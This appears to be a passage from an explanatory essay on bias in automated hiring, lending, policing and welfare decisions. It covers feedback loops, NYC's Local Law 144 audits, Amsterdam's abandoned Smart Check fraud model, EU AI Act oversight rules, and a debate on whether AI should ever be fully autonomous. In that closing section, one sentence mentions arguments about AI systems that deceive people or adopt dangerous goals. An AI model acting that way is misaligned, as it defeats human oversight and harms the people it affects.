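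People can use records to find bias only if they have access to them. The health-care researchers had each patient's score, medical records and race. But the plaintiffs suing Workday have data that doesn't include ages, and Thomas Liu never obtained Uber's ratings by race. Mullainathan accepts this point, and his optimism depends on "proper regulation", which he said did not exist in 2019. Such regulation would require companies to store the data they used to build and test an algorithm, and would need a well-funded agency with trained auditors.

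Rerunning a decision with a different name or sex can still miss bias that works through proxies such as career gaps. Software owners can change a system everywhere at once, but this helps only if they want to remove the bias and know how, and a bad correction spreads just as quickly.

These advantages come from using software, not from removing the reviewer. A company could store every input, rerun every decision and still have a person check each one. Opacity, secrecy and divided responsibility are also common when software only advises. Full automation adds speed and removes a chance to catch mistakes in individual files. But it simplifies one kind of audit, because if no person alters the software's output, an auditor doesn't have to work out whether the software or the reviewers caused a disparity.

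### When a system produces its own evidence

Even complete records can mislead if the system's decisions determine what goes into them. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police records list 60 crimes in district A and 40 in district B. Each day, software sends the only patrol to the district with the higher count, and the patrol records one crime wherever it goes.

| Days elapsed | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B | A's share |
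|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 100 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 365 | 425 | 40 | 91% |

The patrol never visits B, so only A's record grows. An analyst who compared the software's choices with the new records would find that every recorded crime happened where the software had sent the patrol. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from.

Dividing patrols in proportion to the records would not correct the mistake either. A would get 60 of the next 100 patrols and B would get 40. The records would rise to 120 and 80, and A's share would stay at 60% however long the police collected data.

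The police could break the loop by counting crimes per patrol and sending some patrols to both districts. Suppose they choose the district at random on one day in five. Over 100 days, B will get about 10 patrols and A about 90. The patrols will record about 10 crimes in B and 90 in A, or one per patrol in each. Using crimes reported by residents would also help, since those reports depend less on where the patrols go.

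A police chief with a paper map could create the same loop. But the chief might sometimes send a patrol to B because a resident complained or an officer had a hunch, and would learn something about B as a result. Software that runs every day without review includes such exceptions only if someone designs them.

Rejecting people creates a related problem, because it leaves no outcome to learn from. The lender in the earlier example approves loans only below a 10% chance of default, because it earns 10 euros on a repaid loan and loses 90 on a default. Suppose its model predicts that 15% of applicants from one neighbourhood will default, but the true figure is 6%. The lender refuses them all and never discovers the mistake. If the model had predicted 6% when the true figure was 15%, the losses would soon have revealed the error. Data from approved loans therefore tend to correct a model that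 is too lenient but not one that is too harsh.

To find out, the lender could approve 100 of the neighbourhood's applicants at random. If 6% default, the lender will make 94 × 10 − 6 × 90 = 400 euros. If the model was right, the lender will lose 500 euros on average. Human loan officers run such experiments by accident, because some approve people whom others would refuse. The lender loses that source of information when it uses an automated rule that treats identical applications identically.

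### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023. An employer must have an independent auditor test a covered tool every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that believes its recruiters give more weight to another factor can decide it needs no audit, and outsiders can't easily check that decision.

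For each sex and racial group, the auditor reports an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The law also doesn't require comparisons by age or disability, so an audit that met its requirements could have missed iTutorGroup's age rule.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits and found 116 from the law's first 16 months. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the usual warning level. But 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and several lacked it for most.

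Missing data can make an impact ratio almost meaningless. Suppose an employer's tool selected 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, so women's impact ratio is 0.9. Another 400 applicants did not state their sex. If all 400 were women and the tool rejected them, women's selection rate was 450/1,400, or 32%, and their impact ratio was 0.64. If it selected them all instead, women's selection rate was 850/1,400, or 61%, which is higher than men's 50%.

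Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the extreme case where every applicant with missing data belonged to the group in question. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that each group was as common among these applicants as among the rest.

The law allows test data if an employer has too few records, so some audits involved no real applicants. Some used scores from a random-number generator, which can't show how the audited tool treats anyone. Other audits pooled records from several employers, so a company could publish an audit based on few or none of its own applicants.

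The required measure can also miss bias at the cutoff an employer uses. For tools that give scores, the auditor reports what share of each group scored above the median. If two groups are the same size and half of each scored above the median, an employer that interviews only the top 10% of all applicants might interview 14% of one group and 6% of the other. The auditor would report a ratio of 1, but the ratio of interview rates would be 0.43.

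Researchers checked 267 employers with open jobs covered by the law and found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices to applicants, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. This doesn't prove that the others broke the law, since they may not use covered tools or may have decided that theirs are exempt.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". When state auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation. The city had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same material.

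The city agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better training and more technical help with reviewing audits. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts such audits, expect stricter enforcement. This may have little effect on employers that publish nothing, because applicants who never learn that an employer used software will still not complain.

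DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege. The same protection kept Workday's test data from the plaintiffs.

### Directing reviewers to suspect decisions

A published ratio doesn't tell a rejected applicant whether bias affected her own result. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, a paper from August 2026, proposes testing each decision and sending the most suspect ones to a person. For every applicant, the audit changes the protected traits and known proxies to those of the advantaged group, then runs the scoring software again:

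shift = original score − score after the change

An applicant who scored 28 points but would have scored 66 after the change has a shift of −38. If the threshold lies between the two scores, she lost the place because of the traits, and Barach calls the decision "harmed".

The data came from real people's census and criminal justice records, but Barach trained the scoring models that the method audited. The main test treated a predicted income above $50,000 as success in a job application. In that test, reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of the harmed applicants. Reviewing 5% at random found 6%, as did reviewing 5% with priority given to disadvantaged groups. Finding 80% of them required reviewing 34% of all decisions.

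These figures are less impressive than they look, because the audit defines harm using the same calculation it uses to search for it. Anyone able to run both scores could list the rejected applicants who would have passed, 0.9% of all decisions, without reviewing 34%. The test doesn't show that the method finds decisions that are unfair by an independent standard.

The approach also depends on knowing which inputs are proxies. When Barach reversed every decision that the protected traits had changed, the impact ratio for women rose from 0.08 to 0.45, still far below 0.8, partly because education and working hours also differed by sex. Even so, an employer could use the approach to combine automation with human review. Most of the software's decisions would be final, but a person would review any rejection that depended on a protected trait before it took effect.

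### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud model

Amsterdam abandoned its Smart Check model even though the city had almost everything that Mullainathan's argument requires: a readable model, data on groups, an owner who wanted to remove bias and, later, outside scrutiny. Smart Check was supposed to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications to send to investigators. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, so being flagged can be distressing even if it leads to no penalty.

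The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a welfare model that the city began designing in 2019. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, age and nationality. Staff could see how it reached each score. A council representing welfare recipients got the city to remove some variables but opposed the project, arguing in 2022 that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

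The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, so it had no outcomes for people whom staff had not chosen to investigate. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The label was also open to interpretation, so the records may have reflected the investigators' biases.

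Whether the first model was biased against people without Dutch nationality depended on the measure.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged, so that wrongful investigations would be spread evenly across the groups. This would not have equalised the false positive rates in the third row. The table implies that about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of the others were worth investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, non-Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26%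 for Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating.

To reduce the gap, the city changed how much each training example counted. It gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities who were worth investigating and more to those who were not, and did the reverse for those with Western nationalities. In tests, the shares became almost equal, but the gap in the last row grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

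The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications or the model replaced them. The direction of the bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was no better at choosing whom to investigate.

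Chance could explain part of the reversal. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men, a 22% higher rate for women would be a gap of only 1.4 standard errors. If it wrongly flagged 30% of men, the same relative difference would be a gap of 2.8 standard errors, which is hard to explain by chance. The 2023 applicants may also have differed from the people in the older data. Amsterdam set its weights in advance, whereas Meta's system for correcting advert delivery keeps measuring and adjusting while an advert runs.

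Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, ended the pilot in November 2023, although staff had wanted another year to improve the algorithm. He later said it would have been hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project had cost about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 euros for consultants.

After the pilot ended, Pulitzer Center reports, Amsterdam returned to its caseworker process without systematically correcting the bias in it. The city's tests had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that going back to this process was also a decision. Amsterdam's experience supports the claim that bias is easier to measure in software than in people, but gives less support to the claim that it is easier to fix.

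Amsterdam's openness was unusual. Lighthouse Reports had spent more than a year fighting for similar material elsewhere. Rotterdam and the French social security agency said they had never tested their models for bias against vulnerable groups. Even in Amsterdam, privacy law prevented the journalists from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests and sent back totals, some of which it could not fully reproduce.

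### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on makers and users of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and public benefits. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They should be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. A company could comply without reviewing every decision, by having staff monitor the system and intervene when something looks wrong. The GDPR therefore remains the main source of a right to human intervention in an individual case.

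To notice bias, those staff need to compare groups, but the GDPR's limits on sensitive data can prevent a company from doing so. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 put this exception in a new Article 4a, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and extend the legal basis for certain kinds of bias detection, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The exception doesn't supply the data, though, and New York's audits suggest that many applicants' race or sex will remain unknown.

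The same amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the duties on human oversight and data quality for stand-alone systems did not change. Rules on telling people that they are interacting with AI took effect on the original date, but someone who is told that a chatbot is a machine may still not know that software scored their job application.

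### Should AI ever be fully autonomous?

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) go further than requiring oversight of high-risk systems, arguing in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* that no AI should be fully autonomous, however good it becomes. They distinguish systems that pursue objectives people have set, systems that also adapt to their surroundings, and systems that develop their own objectives. They call a system fully autonomous if it develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight.

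By this definition MiDAS was not fully autonomous, because people had chosen its objective and written its rules. A ban on full autonomy would therefore not have prohibited its automated fraud findings. One of the paper's arguments is that AI reproduces and amplifies the social biases in its training data, but this applies just as much to software that pursues fixed objectives or only gives advice. The paper's arguments about systems that deceive people or adopt dangerous goals are more relevant to such a ban.

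Not everyone accepts such a ban. Adewumi and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Liu and others for fully autonomous AI and a 2022 paper in which Riesen makes a moral case for fully autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. They object that Riesen doesn't explain whose laws these would be or how anyone could verify that a weapon obeyed them.

The dispute over welfare decisions is more practical. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than the caseworkers it would replace, whose biases Amsterdam had not tried to correct systematically. Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can only really be established after it has occurred, so even a careful trial may harm someone. Amnesty International and the Dutch campaigner Hans de Zwart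 think governments should not use AI for such decisions at all. The Dutch group Algorithm Audit would allow AI to profile welfare recipients, but only under strict conditions and without using traits such as sex.

De Zwart also asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a system could still be biased, for example by overlooking eligible people in one group more often than in another. But someone it wrongly flagged might receive an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.
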